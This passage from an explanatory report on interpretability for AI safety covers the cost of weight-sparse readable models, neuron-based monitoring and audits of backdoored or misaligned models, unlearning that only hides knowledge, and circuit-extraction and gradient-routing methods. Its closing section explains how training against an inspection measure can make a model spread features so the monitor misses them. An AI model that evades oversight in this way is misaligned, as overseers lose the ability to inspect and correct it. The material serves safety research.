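The penalty for sparse weights can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose a developer spends as much compute as the largest current training run on a weight-sparse model. With a penalty of P, the result is only as capable as a dense model trained with 1/P of that compute. If the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor g each year, they passed that level

ln P / ln g

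years ago. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimated in 2024 that g was between 4 and 5.

| Growth per year | Delay at a 100-fold penalty | Delay at a 1,000-fold penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4.61 / 1.39 = 3.3 years | 6.91 / 1.39 = 5.0 years |
| 5 times | 4.61 / 1.61 = 2.9 years | 6.91 / 1.61 = 4.3 years |

So the readable model would be about three to five years behind if growth has continued at that pace. Better training methods could shorten the delay, because a sparse model trained today might benefit from methods that older dense models lacked. If these methods each year triple what a given amount of compute can achieve, and work equally well for sparse models, the delay would be 1.7 to 2.8 years.

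The calculation extends an estimate from small models to sizes that nobody has tried, where the penalty could be larger or smaller. It also leaves out the compute needed to run the model. A company might accept the abilities of an older model for some sensitive tasks, but every token would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as it would with an ordinary model of the same ability.

### Using the neurons a model already has

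Ordinary training has none of these drawbacks, so a readable model is worth training only if it lets overseers do something they can't do with a dense one. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested how useful the neurons of ordinary open models are for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each job, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each neuron contributes to the output. This requires no extra training or labelled examples.

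The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful for new concerns that no one has collected examples of yet. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream also steered models about as well as trained steering methods.

For audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tested models that researchers had deliberately given one of three problems:

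- a backdoor;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general;
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't mention it.

Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, so comparing the neurons before and after helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This requires a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, so it would be much less useful for something the model learned during its original training.

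Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and concluded that most of them hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the work, they tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the models had to pick a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

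Examining the neurons helped explain how the models hid the answers. In some models, including those produced by the methods that looked most successful on the letter test, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the internal computation. Four other methods seemed to let the model work out the answer and then suppress it near the output. They did this by strengthening neurons that are active on all text, by 3 to 50 times and in one case by hundreds of times.

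Two experiments tested whether the knowledge was still there. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the right answers back to first place. Two other unlearning methods had shifted the activations in one overall direction, and removing that shift raised the share of right answers in first place from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. 新智元 also cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger that supports the same conclusion without examining the model's internals. They retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, and accuracy on other, unrelated facts recovered to 88 percent of its original level.

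Overseers could find this hidden knowledge in networks that had no special training for readability. But the result also shows how much of a network a safety argument would have to cover. Someone who fully understood 99 percent of 460,000 neurons would still have 4,600 left to read, and a few dozen neurons were enough to bring back some of the answers.

Weak activations are another gap. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range. But removing weak activations raises loss by 2.9 percent, which for a model with a loss of 2 is equivalent, by the formula above, to losing about two thirds of the training compute.

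### Extracting circuits from a finished model

Sparse weight decomposition, which Yan, Huang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, gives overseers some of the benefits of sparse connections without training a sparse model. It uses the fewest resources when they need to split only one weight matrix into sparse factors. For one feedforward matrix in GPT-2 Small, the method reached a low error after a few thousand tokens of text, while the alternatives that learn a replacement needed about a million. At equal loss, its circuits for four tasks had fewer connections than those of a transcoder. The same was true for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

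Sparsity itself seems to reduce the number of connections needed to reproduce a behaviour. The researchers also split the GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense factors, in two different ways, and both versions needed more connections. They then inspected six of the most important units in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names. In another test, they edited the original matrix through a single unit. After "The opposite of up is", the edit increased the lead of "down" over "left", and it barely changed the predictions for seven unrelated prompts.

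A variant of the method uses only the weights and no text. It stays closer to the original weights but preserves the model's predictions less well when most entries are zero. This variant is useful for safety work because its units don't depend on someone's choice of sample texts, which might not include a rare trigger.

However, Yan, Huang and colleagues warn that the decomposition can produce different units depending on the sample texts, starting point or level of sparsity, and that the approximation may not match the original model on some inputs. They recommend using the decomposition alongside tests of behaviour and say it can't guarantee coverage of rare cases that matter for safety. It therefore reduces the work of individual investigations but doesn't justify claiming that nothing was missed.

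### Cleaning up only chosen concepts

A monitor for one rare concept would work better if nothing else overlapped with that concept's direction. Selective orthogonalisation is a fine-tuning method that is meant to remove this overlap. It adds random noise, only along the concept's direction, to activations that partly overlap with that direction or point the opposite way. Activations that are perpendicular to it or point exactly the same way get no noise. Training can then reduce the error caused by the noise by rotating other features away from the chosen one.

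The method's developers tested it on the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues. In the smallest example, five features formed a pentagon in two dimensions. After fine-tuning, two of the five had disappeared, and the chosen feature was perpendicular to the other two. Some loss was unavoidable because only one line in two dimensions is perpendicular to the chosen feature, and that line has room for only two features, pointing in opposite directions.

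In a wide layer, reserving a dimension for one feature adds much less overlap among the others. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound on overlap is 0.030. If 100 chosen features each get a reserved dimension, the other 9,900 must share 900 dimensions, and their bound rises only to 0.032. If 500 features each get one, it rises to 0.044. So a network could in principle reserve dimensions for a short list of dangerous concepts while adding little overlap among its other features.

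It is unclear whether this training method can achieve that in a language model. It worked in toy models with up to 1,600 features, with little increase in test error, but failed when inputs contained more than about one active feature on average, and a typical sentence surely contains many. The method also requires the chosen direction to be known in advance, so it can help with known concepts but not with hidden ones.

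Another partial option controls where a model stores knowledge, without making the features there any easier to read. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each parameter. For example, suppose a developer wants to keep knowledge of biology in one block of parameters:

1. The developer labels the training texts that are about biology.
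2. On those texts, the mask stops gradients from reaching parameters outside the block, so only the block learns from them. The model still uses all its parameters to make the prediction.
3. After training, the developer deletes the block or sets it to zero.

The masks work with standard training algorithms and take little code. Features inside the block can overlap as much as they would elsewhere, because the developer never has to tell them apart.

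Imperfect labels are a difficulty, because any biology text without a label can update the whole network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an improved version of the method, called selective gradient masking, and tests it by removing one language from a model trained on children's stories in two languages. The method was robust to deliberate labelling errors. Unlabelled texts in the unwanted language mostly updated the block meant for that language, which suggests that the separation reinforces itself once it has begun.

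The paper also compares the method with filtering the training data to remove knowledge of biology. A weak filter drops only articles about biology, while a strict one also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking keeps all the articles, but the model needs more compute to reach the same loss on the other subjects. One advantage over filtering is that a single training run can give both a full model and a restricted one.

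Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested only hid knowledge, so controlling where in the network a model learns it looks more promising. The developer must still name the dangerous subject before training, and the approach fails if the rest of the network learns enough from related subjects to replace what the developer deleted.

### Small readable models or tools for dense ones

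Readable models could be useful even if no one deploys them. If networks of different sizes solve similar problems in similar ways, researchers could learn common mechanisms from a small weight-sparse model and then look for them in large dense ones. The bridges between sparse and dense models are some evidence for this, and so is the circuit for nested lists, because the mistakes researchers predicted from it also appeared in dense models.

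These examples involve brackets and quotation marks in small models. The abilities that worry overseers most, such as deceiving an evaluator over a long task, may not exist in a model small enough to understand. A mechanism found in a small model is only a hypothesis about a large one, and researchers would have to test it there with tools for dense models.

Researchers can also use readable models to check interpretability tools against known answers. This use doesn't depend on shared mechanisms. For example, Korznikov and colleagues knew which vectors their sparse layer wrote, so they could show that a sparse autoencoder recovered them poorly. A small model is enough for this, although a tool that passes the test may still fail on a larger model.

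The opposing argument is that a company will not deploy a model that costs 100 times as much to run when a competitor has a dense one, so researchers should build tools for the models people actually use. Two leading interpretability teams have moved in this direction. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking models down completely to monitoring them and investigating misbehaviour.

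Lindsey gives urgency as a reason. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers who read only the text may miss more. The team now prioritizes work that could help within 18 months. A readable model several years behind the frontier would help little in that time, unless research on it quickly improved the tools for dense models.

Tools for dense models already give results in detecting known concepts and investigating incidents. The case for them is weaker when overseers need to show that nothing dangerous was missed, because neither team's new priorities include a complete account of a model. Small readable models don't provide one for a large model either, but they let researchers study what a complete account would involve.

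Either approach could fail in the same way as a readability penalty, if developers train a model to score well on the measure they use to inspect it. Suppose the measure counts only activations above 0.5. It detects a feature with an activation of 1 on a single neuron. If the same feature is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each has an activation of 0.1 and the measure misses it, but the next layer can combine the hundred small signals to recover the full value of 1. If the feature helps with the task but worsens the model's score on the measure, training favors spreading it out, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

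Choosing between finished models by their readability scores creates a milder form of the same pressure, because it favours models whose problems the score misses. Exact zeros are safer than a score in that nothing passes through a connection whose weight is zero, whatever the training rewarded. But a network can still represent a feature as a combination of several nodes, and counting zeros won't reveal it. Developers who train for readability therefore need to keep some of their inspection methods out of both training and model selection.
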